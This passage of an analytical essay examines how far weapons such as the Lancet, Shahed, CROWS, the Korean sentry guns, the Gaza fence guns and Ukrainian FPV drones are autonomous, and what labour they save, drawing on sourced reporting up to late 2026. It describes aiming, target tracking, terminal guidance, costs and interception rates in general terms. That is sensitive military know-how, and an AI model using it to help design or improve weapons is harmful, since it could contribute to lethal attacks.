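Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition that its army has used widely in Ukraine since 2022, works more like the Harop. One crew flies a reconnaissance drone and finds a howitzer or an air-defence vehicle. A second crew launches the Lancet from a catapult, and an operator steers it by video. It is often estimated to cost around 35,000 dollars, far less than most of its targets.

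In 2023 Russian media began to advertise a version of the Lancet loitering munition that could recognise targets itself. Published films show a box settling around a vehicle and staying there as the Lancet approaches. This shows that the software can follow an object, but not whether the software or the operator selected it. Following an object that a person has marked is terminal guidance, which the Russian and Ukrainian armies later fitted to some FPV drones, the small drones that pilots fly through an onboard camera.

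Ukrainian troops learned to set out wooden and inflatable guns as decoys, and Lancet crews wasted some of their weapons on them. Trained operators watching the video had mistaken the decoys for real guns. Software that makes the same mistake isn't necessarily worse than a soldier, although it could repeat the mistake in every weapon that carries it.

### Shahed and Geran

The Shahed-136 is a one-way attack drone that avoids the problem of recognising targets by flying to preset coordinates and exploding there. Iran designed it, and Russia builds its own version, the Geran-2. Soldiers enter the coordinates and launch it from a rack or a truck. It then navigates for hundreds of kilometres using satellite signals and measurements of its own movement. In the basic version, nobody steers it after launch.

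Germany was already using an autopilot in 1944 to fly the V-1 flying bomb at London, but could aim it only at something about as large as a city. Satellite navigation lets users aim a Shahed at a building. Like a welding robot, the Shahed goes to a position set in advance, but nobody has to hold its target in place, because a power station doesn't move.

The price is uncertain. Common estimates for the propeller version range from 20,000 to 50,000 dollars, but leaked documents suggest that Russia originally agreed to pay Iran about 193,000 dollars each, in a deal that also covered starting Russian production.

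Russia now launches far more long-range drones than it did in 2023. In November 2023 Ukrainian officials described 75 drones in one night as the largest drone attack of the war, according to a Reuters report in Avaz's *Ukrajina saopćila da je oborila osam ruskih dronova*. Two years later Russia used 5,445 long-range drones in a month, according to Ukrainian air force figures in SITA's *Rusko v novembri proti Ukrajine zintenzívnilo útoky dronmi*. During the last full week of November 2026 it launched an average of 273 a day, more than three times the number in the 2023 attack.

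These totals include decoys, and the interception rates also come from Ukraine, which has reasons to present its defences favourably. The table uses statements by President Zelensky in The Kyiv Independent's *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*, and by the Ukrainian General Staff in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down*.

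| Period in 2026 | Launched | Share stopped, all types | Share stopped, propeller | Share stopped, jet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September, up to the 26th | More than 2,730 jets; no total for all types | – | Over 90% | About 55% |
| October | 6,473 | 75% | 89% | 66% |
| 22–28 November | More than 1,900, including decoys | 83% | 91%, including decoys | 77% |

Advance.hr's *Ruski plan za novu generaciju udarnih dronova* (2026) explains that the jet-powered versions fly faster than the propeller drones and can cruise at four to seven kilometres, out of reach of some of the mobile gun teams that had worked well against the older type. In the last full week of November, jets made up nearly 60 percent of launches, and October's interception rates imply about the same share. By the November figures, about 255 jets got through, nearly four in five of all the drones that did. Russia gained these extra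 hits mainly from speed and height, which have little to do with artificial intelligence. Ukraine then raised the share of jets it stopped by about 20 percentage points in two months. Zelensky had said in September that Ukraine was increasing production of interceptor drones, but one good week is weak evidence that they caused the improvement.

Russia can keep launching drones when only 17 percent reach the target, because nobody is aboard and it can absorb the losses. No air force could keep sending pilots on raids with that success rate. Russell's argument that a weapon can be much less reliable than a self-driving car applies especially well here, since this rate is evidently enough for Russia to continue.

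The Shahed also saves much more labour than the Reaper. It needs no pilot, no one to watch its video and no mechanics after launch, and those jobs account for most of the Guardian's 210 people. Planners still choose the targets and routes, and soldiers move, fuel, program and launch each drone. Russia does not publish the size of its launch crews, so an exact comparison with the Predator's 168 is not possible. Factory labour also offsets some of the saving, because workers have to build a new aircraft for every attack.

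Drones that fly without a pilot can also create work for thousands of people on the defending side. Ukraine uses aircraft, missile troops, jamming units, drone crews and mobile gun teams to stop them, and some of these have to be on duty at any hour.

Russia has tried to adapt the Shahed to hit moving targets. Since 2025, Ukrainian officials have reported finding cameras and computers capable of machine vision in the wreckage. It is unclear how often these drones have chosen their own targets. Russia has often put a human operator back in control when the target could move. Ukrainian reports describe Shaheds with video links that let distant operators steer them into trains and vehicles.

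Zelensky said on 26 September 2026 that Russia planned to spend 12 billion dollars on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027. He cited internal Russian documents obtained by Ukrainian intelligence, but Advance.hr notes that Ukraine has not published them and Moscow has not confirmed the claim. The sum would be about 6 percent of the 202.6 billion dollars that Russia plans to spend on defence in 2027, according to a Reuters report summarised in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia plans record $202.6B defense spending in 2027* (2026). At an illustrative price of 100,000 dollars each, that budget would buy 10,000 weapons a month, compared with the roughly 3,900 jet drones that Russia launched in October.

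### Fixed targets first, people last

All of these weapons are unmanned, but someone has to prepare and launch each one. A one-way weapon never needs repair after its flight because it is destroyed in use. The weapons differ mainly in the stage at which they are autonomous.

| Weapon | Autonomous at which stage? | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Predator and Reaper | Take-off and landing on newer Reapers, under supervision | Choose and attack targets, watch video, arm and repair the aircraft |
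| Harpy | Search, choice of a radar, dive | Choose the area and launch |
| Harop | Parts of the flight; not the choice of target when an operator uses the video | Find the target, order or cancel the dive |
| Kargu-2 | Possibly choice of target and dive in its self-steering mode; none under manual control | Launch, and in manual use steer |
| Lancet | Possibly the last stretch; the maker's side claims more | Scout, launch, steer |
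| Shahed and Geran | The whole flight to fixed coordinates; not the final approach on versions that operators steer | Choose the coordinates, fuel and launch |

Pilotless weapons could attack fixed places in the 1940s and radars by the 1980s. A weapon needs only coordinates to find a fixed place, and it can find a radar by its signal, which little else resembles. In an August 2021 statement that Rešlová also reprints, the International Committee of the Red Cross said that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against certain types of military objects, for short periods and in areas without civilians. The Harpy fits the first part of that description because it attacks radars.

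Vehicles are an intermediate case. In 2003 American bombers attacked an Iraqi armoured column with weapons that released small charges, each with sensors to pick out a vehicle below. These charges chose their own targets eighteen years before the Libya report. But an aircrew had already found the column, the charges searched only a small area for a few seconds, and a hot tank in open desert is unusually easy to detect. A truck under trees on a road that refugees also use is much harder to pick out.

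People are even harder for software to identify as targets. Body heat alone doesn't distinguish a soldier from a farmer or a deer, so software has to judge by clothing, posture and what the person is carrying, all of which can change quickly. In Kallenborn's example, a Harpy, which targets radars, would not attack a child, but he warns that an image-recognition system might mistake the child for a soldier.

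## Remote weapon stations and sentry guns on guarded borders

If software can't reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, an army can put its weapon where farmers aren't allowed to go. East Germany did this with weapons set off by tripwires. Since the 2000s, South Korea and Israel have done it with camera-equipped guns on two of the most closely guarded borders in the world. These guns resemble a simpler machine, the remote weapon station, which armies mount on truck roofs mainly to protect gunners.

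### CROWS

A remote weapon station is a powered gun mount with cameras, which a gunner aims and fires from a screen. The US Army's version, CROWS (Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station), sits on the roof of an armoured vehicle and takes a machine gun or an automatic grenade launcher. According to *CROWS*, a report by the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, the roof mount has a cradle for the gun, motors to turn and tilt it, an ammunition container with a feed, a laser rangefinder, and day and night cameras. The gunner's display and joystick are inside the vehicle.

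The gunner watches the camera picture and moves the joystick, and the motors swing the gun to match. The rangefinder measures the distance so the aim can allow for the bullet's drop. The Army's equipment office, PEO Soldier (2006), describes the mount as stabilised on two axes, which means when the truck pitches over a bump, the motors tilt the gun the other way and the aim stays roughly where it was.

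The gunner of a remote weapon station still picks the targets, sitting inside the vehicle a metre or two below the gun. The station has greatly improved his chances of survival, but the vehicle needs as many soldiers as before. StrategyPage (2020), a military news site, writes that gunners in open turrets used to make up a disproportionate share of casualties, and that the US Army now has more than 10,000 remote stations in service. In *CROWS are flying to the Army Reserve*, an article from DVIDS, the US military's own news service, a reservist is glad that the gunner now rides in the back seat.

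The gunner loses some awareness by moving inside the vehicle. In autumn 2009 the Army compared military police using CROWS with a platoon whose gunners stood behind armour shields on the roof. The CROWS gunners shot more accurately at long range from moving vehicles, but they struggled to notice people close to the vehicle and took longer to work out where enemy fire was coming from, because they could no longer hear it properly or glance around. The day camera covers 47 degrees and the thermal camera only 10.

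Soldiers learn to shoot with CROWS quickly. After four or five days of training, a military policeman told DVIDS that it was "a lot like Call of Duty". But CROWS didn't automate reloading, repairs or cleaning, which are slow, dirty jobs done outside on the roof. A machine gun that fires 800 rounds a minute empties a 200-round belt in fifteen seconds, and then somebody has to open the container and lay in a new one. A powered charger can work the gun's bolt from inside the vehicle, which clears some misfires, but somebody still has to pick out a torn cartridge case, replace a broken part or scrape out the soot by hand.

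### The SGR-A1

A sentry gun is a fixed remote weapon station with software that detects and tracks intruders. Some also challenge the intruder before anyone fires. In 2003 the South Korean government began paying for one to guard the Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), a strip four kilometres wide and about 250 long that separates the country from North Korea. Samsung Techwin, then Samsung's weapons maker, developed the gun, called the SGR-A1, with Korea University and produced prototypes in 2006. It stood 1.2 metres high, weighed 117 kilograms and cost around 200,000 dollars.

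The software relieves the sentry of staring at an empty field. *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007) reports that the gun uses a low-light camera and pattern recognition to distinguish people from animals and objects. A laser measures the distance, and the mount keeps the camera and the gun on the person as he moves. The usual weapon was a K-3 light machine gun, though the Army could also fit a 40 mm grenade launcher.

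The gun's most unusual feature is its ability to challenge intruders, but accounts of this conflict. *DMZ Tech & Robots*, a web page for American veterans of the zone, describes a gun that asks for an access code when somebody comes within ten metres. If the answer is wrong, it can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or use the machine gun. Army Technology describes an operator who tries to identify the intruder through the robot's audio and video link and can order it to fire if he fails. The Register's *South Korea to field gun-cam robots on DMZ*, from 2007, found no sign that the gun could warn anybody. The Register was probably wrong, since a South Korean deputy minister had boasted of the gun's voice recognition. Ten metres is very close for challenging an armed infiltrator, though, and that figure may only describe how near a person has to be for the software to recognise the words.

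The published ranges also vary, partly because they measure different things. *DMZ Tech & Robots* gives four kilometres by day and two by night for detecting and tracking people. Another figure is an "effective range" of 3.2 kilometres. A light machine gun like the K-3 is accurate to about a kilometre at most, so all these published distances must describe the range of the cameras.

The Register expected the guns at the border before the end of 2007. The Army began a trial in June 2010 at a single guard post in the central sector, according to Army Technology, which cites the South Korean news agency Yonhap. An official said that if the tests went well, the guns would be installed along the whole zone. The government classified the project and has never published the number of guns installed. The prototypes and the trial are established, but reports of wider deployment give no count that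 outsiders can check. Whether any of the guns has fired at a person also remains secret.

People still dispute whether the SGR-A1 could fire without a human command. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University described a fully automatic mode, and large news outlets repeated the claim. A Samsung Techwin spokesman replied in 2010 that the robots could watch automatically but not fire automatically. TribLive's *Militaries growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* reports the company's position that a person in a remote bunker must decide whether to fire, but also that experts warn an operator could hack the robot to remove this requirement. Human Rights Watch (2012), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, called the SGR-A1 only a "precursor" to such weapons and wrote that it fires "if a human grants the command".

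Both sides may be right. The gun could already find a person, stay aimed at him and fire on an electronic signal. Whether it waits for an operator then depends mostly on software and orders, and the Army could change both without telling anyone. The company's statement describes the guns as it says it built them, which is weak evidence of what a government might do with them in a war.

Human Rights Watch published a photograph of the robot in a test with a surrendering enemy soldier. Even if the software recognises raised hands perfectly and holds its fire, someone still has to walk out, search the soldier and bring him in.

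### The Super aEgis II and automatic fire

DoDaam, a smaller South Korean company, built a heavier sentry gun called the Super aEgis II. StrategyPage reports that it carries a 12.7 mm machine gun and can detect a person at 3,000 metres by day and 2,200 by night. Its loudspeaker can project a spoken warning up to 3,000 metres. An operator in a bunker normally oversees several guns and decides whether to fire. *DMZ Tech & Robots* quotes DoDaam's vice-president, Park Sung-ho, as hoping that such machines would reduce the number of soldiers an army needs.

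The original version could fire by itself. In 2015 a DoDaam engineer said customers had asked for safeguards because they were afraid the gun would make a mistake. In response, the company required an operator to enter a password before the gun could shoot. StrategyPage says the company can change most of the safeguards if a customer asks. It adds that outsiders don't seem to know whether the gun has ever fired on people in automatic mode.

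A hypothetical example shows why customers were worried. Few people have entered the DMZ since 1953, and it has become one of the largest nature reserves in the world. Suppose the cameras on one stretch pick up 10,000 animals and one human intruder in a year, and the software mistakes one animal in a thousand for a person. It is right about 99.9 percent of the animals but still raises ten false alarms for each real one. An operator could dismiss each false alarm after a glance at a screen, but in automatic mode the gun would fire ten bursts of heavy machine-gun fire into the zone, with nervous North Korean soldiers on the other side.

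Recognising people perfectly would not be enough either. An empty strip of land makes people much easier to detect, but their intentions would still be unclear. According to StrategyPage, most of those who try to cross are North Koreans hoping for asylum, and a shouted warning usually persuades them to identify themselves or turn round. South Korean soldiers also go into the zone.

### A broken firing pin

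At 7:41 a.m. on 3 May 2020, four North Korean bullets hit a South Korean guard post. The soldiers inside had a K-6 heavy machine gun mounted so that they could fire it from a control room. Yang reports in *Remote K-6 Did Not Operate During GP Response Fire* that the post's commander tried to fire the gun at 8:01, but it did not fire. An assistant gunner attempted emergency repairs three times without success.

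StrategyPage identifies the weapon as a Super aEgis II and guesses that its sensors may not have detected anybody. The South Korean military said, probably correctly, that the gun's firing pin had broken. In a second report, Yang describes soldiers quickly moving a K-3 into place and firing it at 8:13. They fired a K-6 by hand a few minutes later.

United Nations Command (2020), which supervises the armistice, confirmed that the South Koreans took 32 minutes to return fire. The broken gun accounts for about 12 of those minutes. In the other 20, the soldiers took up their positions, found the bullet marks and reported them to a battalion commander, who was on his way to work and had to decide what to do. An automatic gun could have saved those 20 minutes only by firing without an order. The UN Command judged that the South Korean return fire also broke the armistice, so a faster response may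 not have been better.

Guns on remote mounts also need routine inspection, which carries risks. In April 2025 a soldier inspecting a K-6 at another guard post accidentally fired a live round towards North Korea, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Accidental Machine Gun Discharge Toward North at Western Front GOP*.

### The guns on the Gaza fence

Israel began installing remotely fired guns along its fence with Gaza in 2007. Soldiers call the system Roeh-Yoreh ("sees and shoots"). Ynet's *IDF deploys new anti-terror system around Gaza* describes a camera and a machine gun that soldiers in an operations room could fire at the push of a button. According to The National's *Israel paves the way for killing by remote control*, the guns stood on watchtowers every few hundred metres, and young women operated them with a joystick.

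Michigan Public's *The View Of Gaza, On 24/7 Video* (2016) describes a windowless room on a small base at Nahal Oz, from which soldiers controlled a gun a couple of miles away. They watched screens 24 hours a day. They saw farmers leading donkeys and a family's house being rebuilt after the last war, and had to spot anyone planting a bomb. Keeping each seat filled around the clock took about four people, as it does for a drone pilot's seat. The guns still needed less labour than a guard in every tower, but they created a new job that was tedious and hard to do well.

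Watching many cameras can give a soldier a better view than standing at the fence. In *"A room of one's own(?)" in battlespace*, a study of women soldiers in Israeli war rooms, one soldier says, "You see more than the soldiers in the field see". American CROWS gunners, who had one narrow camera picture, found that they saw less through it than they would have in person. Both groups depend on equipment that an enemy can break.

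By 2021 the guns were part of a new $1.1 billion barrier with radar, cameras and an underground wall. Hamas broke through it on the morning of 7 October 2023, in an attack that killed about 1,200 people. Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that Hamas used drones of a type sold online for as little as $6,500 to knock out cameras, communications and remotely controlled guns. According to the Middle East Institute, which relied partly on Hamas's own footage, drones dropped explosives on the generators of communications towers and into some of the gun turrets, while snipers shot at cameras and exposed ammunition boxes. Hamas also fired about 3,000 rockets in 20 minutes, which drove soldiers into shelters.

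A remotely fired gun needs a working camera, power, a link to the operations room and an operator there. It fails if an attacker removes any one of these, and Hamas attacked all of them. The soldiers in the operations room at Nahal Oz were unarmed and only a short drive from the fence. Gunmen stormed the base, killed 15 of the women observers and took seven to Gaza.

Where the equipment survived, one soldier indoors could still stop a group of armed men. Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost* describes how Isabella Sanger, a 23-year-old lookout, saw attackers driving off in a stolen army vehicle and fired on them with a remote gun. They abandoned the vehicle, and she tracked them on her screen and killed them.

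Israel's army and its internal security service have since blamed their intelligence failure on relying on technology at the expense of people, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* makes a similar criticism of the remote guns and sensors. This is fair, but the guns had been reasonably suited to a smaller problem. A few operators with cameras and machine guns can stop a man crawling towards a fence at night, but they can't hold a border against thousands of attackers who have studied the equipment for years. The Register made the same point about the SGR-A1 in 2007, writing that an army would easily destroy such fixed guns and that they would serve mainly as a tripwire. It thought a single company or battalion could destroy them with its own weapons, without tanks or artillery,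 and at Gaza the attackers needed only hobby drones and rifles.

Automatic fire would have helped only a little. A gun that needs no operator can keep shooting after it loses its link to the control room, but not after a sniper breaks its camera. Automatic guns would also have been pointing at people who farmed and protested near the fence for the sixteen years before the attack.

### Crowd control in Hebron

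In September 2022 Israeli journalists reported that the army had installed a remotely operated launcher above a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, a city in the occupied West Bank where settlers live among Palestinians under army guard. The launcher could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and used an aiming system from the Israeli company Smart Shooter. The army said it was testing remote control for crowd dispersal and that the system would not fire live ammunition.

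This device was meant to coerce people into leaving by hurting those who stayed, without a soldier having to stand in range of their stones. But a crowded street is less suitable for a sentry gun than the DMZ, because residents have every right to be there. Their presence doesn't mark them as a threat, so an operator has to judge from a screen who is throwing stones and who is walking home. The launcher could take over some of the riot policing at the checkpoint below, but very little of its daily work, because soldiers still had to check papers, search bags and make arrests.

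### South Korea's plan to 2040

South Korea has a strong reason to want machines on its border, because it has fewer and fewer young men to draft. Its active force shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* reports that the number of conscripts could soon fall from 220,000 a year to around 160,000.

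On 7 April 2026 Ahn Gyu-back, then defence minister, announced that the Army would cut its frontline outpost troops from about 22,000 to roughly 6,000. These outposts run along the fence at the southern edge of the DMZ and are separate from the guard posts inside the zone, such as the one hit in 2020. If the troops on all shifts were spread evenly along 250 kilometres, the cut would reduce them from 88 to 24 per kilometre. The other 16,000 would move to bases further back and come forward in an emergency (Yun 2026, *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops*). Ahn soon had to reassure the public about the pace, saying that the target date was 2040 and that there was "no need to fear that troop numbers will be reduced tomorrow" (TASS, *South Korea to pivot to AI border surveillance amid baby shortage*).

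The Army gave parliament a more detailed timetable on 19 October 2026. VOA's *한국 육군, GOP 경비여단 창설 계획. 최전방 경계작전 일원화 위해* reports most of the dates below, and The Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs* reports the date for the rebuilt guard post.

| Date | What the Army plans |
|---|---|
| October 2027 | Specialised outpost guard units in the 5th and 22nd Divisions |
| 2028 | Upgrade of the existing sensor and camera system on the fence |
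| 2029 | A rebuilt guard post inside the zone with no soldiers in peacetime |
| 2031 | AI-based surveillance of the coast |
| 2033 | An AI system to manage border guarding |
| 2040 | Soldiers and unmanned systems guarding the border together, with about 6,000 outpost troops |

The brigades of each frontline division now take turns guarding the fence. The specialised units would guard it full time, so the combat brigades behind them could train instead. If the first two units work well, the Army wants to form larger ones for whole corps.

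Most of the new equipment is for watching the border. Cameras, radar and other sensors would detect movement, and software would pick out what seems to be a person. An alarm would then alert an operator to check the screen, and troops would go to the spot if necessary. The Army also wants legged robots and drones for patrolling. The attack systems it lists are exploding drones, fixed remotely fired weapons and a system against enemy drones.

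The rebuilt guard post best shows what a stretch of the border might look like. The Army will spend 14.4 billion won, roughly 10 million dollars, on a tower with cameras, laser scanners, foliage-penetrating radar, and a remotely fired 12.7 mm machine gun and 40 mm grenade launcher. The post would be unmanned in peacetime, and soldiers will go there only for particular operations. The published description includes nothing about firing without an operator. With no soldiers stationed there, the nearest assistant gunner would be much further away than in 2020 if a firing pin broke.

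The Army may not have enough computers for all this. The Asia Business Daily's *Only 1% of Needed GPUs Secured, No Place to Store Them* reports that the military estimates it needs about 50,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI software, and has around 500 (the holdings listed in the article add up to 571). The defence research agency gave up a plan to get another 320 because it had nowhere to put them. Security rules forbid the use of commercial data centres, and the military's own would have to be underground and protected against electromagnetic pulses, which would cost more than 2 trillion won.

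The plan can probably go ahead despite the shortage, because the 50,000 covers everything the military would like to do with AI. Software that spots a person in a camera picture needs very little computing and can run on a small machine next to the camera. The shortage is a greater threat to the central management system due in 2033 and to training better software on the military's own pictures.

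### Have the sentries gone or only moved?

According to the Army, most of the 16,000 soldiers will simply move from the fence to a base in the rear, where they will wait for an alarm, and some of the combat soldiers will get more time to train. Yun mentions critics who question whether technology can fully make up for the soldiers' absence from the fence.

The machines do save labor. Watching is a large part of a sentry's work, and software does it well because it never gets bored or falls asleep. Keeping two sentries in each of ten towers around the clock would take 84 people working 40-hour weeks. If each tower had a gun instead and one operator could look after five guns, two operators on duty would be enough, which would take about eight people. Even with a generous allowance for mechanics and a response team, that is a real reduction. Whether the Army becomes smaller depends on what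 it does with the people it has freed.

South Korea's army shrank by about 110,000 people between 2019 and 2025, nearly seven times as many as the plan would take off the fence. The cause was the birth rate, not sentry guns. *What Lee Jae Myung's selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military* (Yi, 2026) describes the president's proposal to cut ordinary conscript service from 18 months to 10, which may shrink the army further. With an intake of 160,000 a year, 18 months' service keeps 240,000 conscripts in uniform at any time, and 10 months' would keep about 133,000, not counting those who would choose to serve longer as sergeants. The rear bases may therefore not have 16,000 spare soldiers for long. By 2040 the cameras could be doing the work of soldiers the Army no longer has, and it would then be reasonable to say that the cameras had replaced them.

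Some of the work is also moving out of the Army. The ministry wants private companies to guard more of its rear bases and the Coast Guard to take over watching the coast. It is also looking for about 50,000 technical specialists to operate advanced weapons. This plan requires fewer young guards but more people with skills that are hard to find.

The hardest job to automate is going into the demilitarized zone itself. On 21 September 2026 a North Korean mine injured three soldiers near the line between the two Koreas. UA.News' *South Korea plans to create border guard brigades* reports that they were clearing a route for an inspection. In October South Korea's army chief, General Kim Kyu-ha, said he had told the American commander in Korea that "robots and drones should go in instead". The Korea Times' *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* reports that the American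 agreed, but that both men wanted thorough testing first. Kim worried that a robot might wander across the line and set off an incident. A four-legged robot could probably be used to look for mines sooner than to clear a path. It would also be the first of these border machines that has to cope with mud, slopes and undergrowth, since the guns and cameras on the fence are fixed in place.

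## Small attack drones in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022 both armies in Ukraine have flown large numbers of small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots usually fly straight into the target. The front runs for more than a thousand kilometres through fields, woods and ruined villages, whereas the sentry guns on the Korean and Gaza borders are fixed in place and cover ground that their owners have surveyed and fenced. Drones now cause most of the casualties at the front in Ukraine. Nearly all FPV drones still have a pilot, although software has begun to take over the last few hundred metres of the flight.

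### A crew at work

An FPV set consists of a simple four-rotor drone, a control station, and goggles that show the pilot what the drone's camera sees. In *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of an event at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, researcher Kateryna Bondar gives the average price as 200 to 1,000 dollars and the range as 5 to 15 kilometres. The range has since grown. In Channel 24's *Не на оптоволокні*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov brigade says Russian FPV drones normally work at up to 30 kilometres, and occasionally at 50 or 60 if a larger winged drone carries them part of the way.

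Crews commonly have three or four people. One fits the battery and explosive charge and carries the drone to the launch spot. The pilot flies it from a dugout or cellar. His goggles block his view of his surroundings, so a navigator sits beside him with a map and tells him where to turn. A fourth person may drive and look after the aerials and generator.

The crew also depends on people elsewhere. A separate observing crew, flying a camera drone higher up, usually finds the target and films what happens to it. Observers can mark what they find on a shared digital map, where other units see it immediately. Almost all the manual work takes place before take-off, some of it in workshops behind the front, where soldiers test new drones, repair faulty ones and adapt them to the latest jamming.

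Flying an FPV drone by hand is hard to learn. The pilot has to control tilt, turn and power all the time, whereas a consumer camera drone hovers by itself when the pilot lets go of the sticks. Basic courses generally take several weeks and start on a simulator, and pilots need much longer to become good.

### Who counts the hits

In 2022 artillery caused most of the casualties. By early 2025 drones were causing about 70 percent of them, by a common estimate, and in 2026 Ukrainian officials claimed a higher share. Most of the higher figures come from Mykhailo Fedorov, who was defence minister until July 2026.

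| Reported in 2026 | Source of the figure | What it measures | Drones' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Oleksiy Melnyk, Razumkov Center, Kyiv | Russian casualties | 70–80% |
| June | Fedorov, as minister | Hits on the enemy | Over 90% |
| July | Fedorov, as former minister | Russian losses along the front | About 95% |
| September | Fedorov, as former minister | Battlefield strikes | 95% |

Melnyk's estimate appears in the Kyiv Independent's *Russian losses to Ukrainian drones surge in early October, Madyar says* (2026). The June figure comes from *Since start of year, Defence Forces have struck more than 800,000 enemy* (2026), by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET. Fedorov gave the July figure to the New York Times, according to NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*. The September figure comes from Thomas's *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (2026).

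Drones can account for a much larger share of strikes than of casualties, because most of their targets are not people. In May, according to Fedorov, Ukrainian drones struck more than 181,000 targets and killed or seriously wounded 31,530 soldiers. The other targets included vehicles, guns, depots and Russian drones.

The Ukrainian military counts its own drone hits. Crews upload video of each hit to Delta, the army's digital battle map. Brave1, a government agency that supports weapons start-ups, checks the video. The Defence Ministry used this method to count 302,000 Russians killed or wounded by drones between 1 January and 25 October, according to Censor.NET's *302,000 Russian troops have been killed or wounded by Defense Forces drones* (2026).

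Video makes it harder to invent a hit, but it favours drones, since a shell has no camera. Units also have a reason to report as many hits as they can, because they earn points for each confirmed hit and exchange the points for drones, jamming equipment and spare parts. A unit that films many hits can therefore get more drones and film more hits. The commander of Ukraine's National Guard wrote in Channel 24's *Кожні три хвилини* (2026) that his units had collected more than a million points, worth about 130 million dollars in equipment.

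Ukraine's own figures allow a rough check of the 95 percent. The ministry credits drones with 32,739 Russian casualties in September, which would be 71 percent of the 46,230 total Russian losses the General Staff estimates for that month. The real share may be higher, because the two bodies count differently and some drone hits must go unfilmed. But as a share of casualties, Melnyk's 70 to 80 percent fits the published data better than Fedorov's 95. All these numbers come from one side in the war, and nobody outside can verify them.

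### Terminal guidance

FPV drones often fail in the last few seconds of an attack. The pilot steers by radio, and soldiers protect valuable vehicles with small jammers that drown out the signal when a drone comes close. Even without jamming, a drone that dives towards a road can drop behind a hill or a row of trees and lose its radio link. The picture can also arrive two to three seconds late, according to Bondar's main study of the subject, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS). In that time, a truck doing 40 kilometres an hour moves more than 20 metres.

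Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over this last stretch. The pilot flies to within sight of a vehicle, as before, and marks it on the screen. A small computer on the drone then looks for the same object in each new picture from the camera and steers towards it. If the radio link then fails, the drone carries on, because it no longer needs the pilot to steer it.

The wartime homing torpedoes worked in much the same way, repeatedly correcting their course towards a noise. A truck is a much poorer signal than the noise of a ship's propeller, because it looks different from every angle and may resemble the truck beside it. The pilot does the hardest part by finding the enemy truck in the landscape and marking it, so the software only has to follow it.

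One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, told CSIS that its guidance module cost 50 to 100 dollars. At that price an army can afford to lose one with every drone.

The guidance is not very precise. Pilots told Bondar that it brings a drone within a "reasonable" distance of the chosen point, which on a tank means hitting the tank but not necessarily a weak spot. A hit therefore doesn't always destroy the target. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Майже половина вражених дронами ворожих цілей знищується* (2026), the National Guard's commander says his drone crews have hit more than 316,000 targets since 2022 and destroyed almost 150,000 of them.

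### From 15 percent to 75

The March 2025 CSIS study gives the best-known estimate of this software's effect. It puts the hit rate at about 10 to 20 percent for ordinary drones and 70 to 80 percent for drones with autonomous navigation. Crews that had needed eight or nine drones per target often needed only one or two.

These numbers come from interviews, not from a trial or flight records. Bondar spoke to dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and writes that several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on the figures. Their agreement is some evidence for the figures, since many of them had seen a lot of missions, but some sold the software and others wanted the army to buy more of it.

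The study's figures are also slightly inconsistent. It describes the improvement as three to four times, but going from 15 to 75 percent is a fivefold increase. Only the top of the lower range, 20 percent, gives a factor near four. Pilots at the front told Bondar that missions with small, cheap FPV drones mostly succeeded 10 to 15 percent of the time, while highly skilled pilots typically reached 30 to 50 percent. For a highly skilled pilot, the software would therefore multiply the hit rate by roughly 1.5 to 2.5.

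The success rate also depends on which flights are counted. The software cannot help if a drone crashes on take-off or loses its signal halfway, because the pilot hasn't marked a target yet. A manufacturer who counts only flights in which the software locked on will therefore report a much higher success rate than a sergeant who counts every drone he unpacked. The study does not say which flights its interviewees had in mind.

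### The trial of September 2026

In early September 2026, Brave1 and the Defence Ministry tested the technology by inviting seven companies to attack a moving, lightly armoured vehicle, according to Censor.NET's *Ministry of Defense and Brave1 tested AI-guided drones*. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to the vehicle from at least 500 metres away and then hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Each company had up to three attempts and needed two hits to pass. Six of the seven passed, and Brave1 recommended their products for purchase.

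This is better evidence than interviews, because every company faced the same task and could visibly fail it. Still, three attempts are too few to tell us much about any single product. A drone that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time, and one that hits 75 percent of the time would pass about 84 percent of the time. If every drone hit 75 percent of the time, we would expect about six of the seven companies to pass, and six did. If the rate were 15 percent, the chance of six passes would be less than one in a million. But six passes would also be unsurprising if the rate were 60 percent or 90 percent.

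The trial therefore suggests that the software works well once the drone has reached its target area. It is weaker evidence of how the software would perform at the front, because the published conditions mention no jamming, fog or decoys, and nobody was shooting at the pilots. The drones were also fairly large, with frames of more than ten inches and a payload of at least two kilograms.

The ministry also announced that AI-guided hits had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it gave neither the starting number nor the current one. The starting number was probably low. Bondar writes that the Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions in 2024, when the country made about two million drones. If such drones had made half a percent of all hits in January, a tenfold rise would bring them to about 5 percent, and people would still be steering the drones all the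 way to the target in the other 95 percent.

The rise also doesn't show that the software improved. An army that buys ten times as many guidance modules will get about ten times as many AI-guided hits even if the software stays the same.

### Labour per hit

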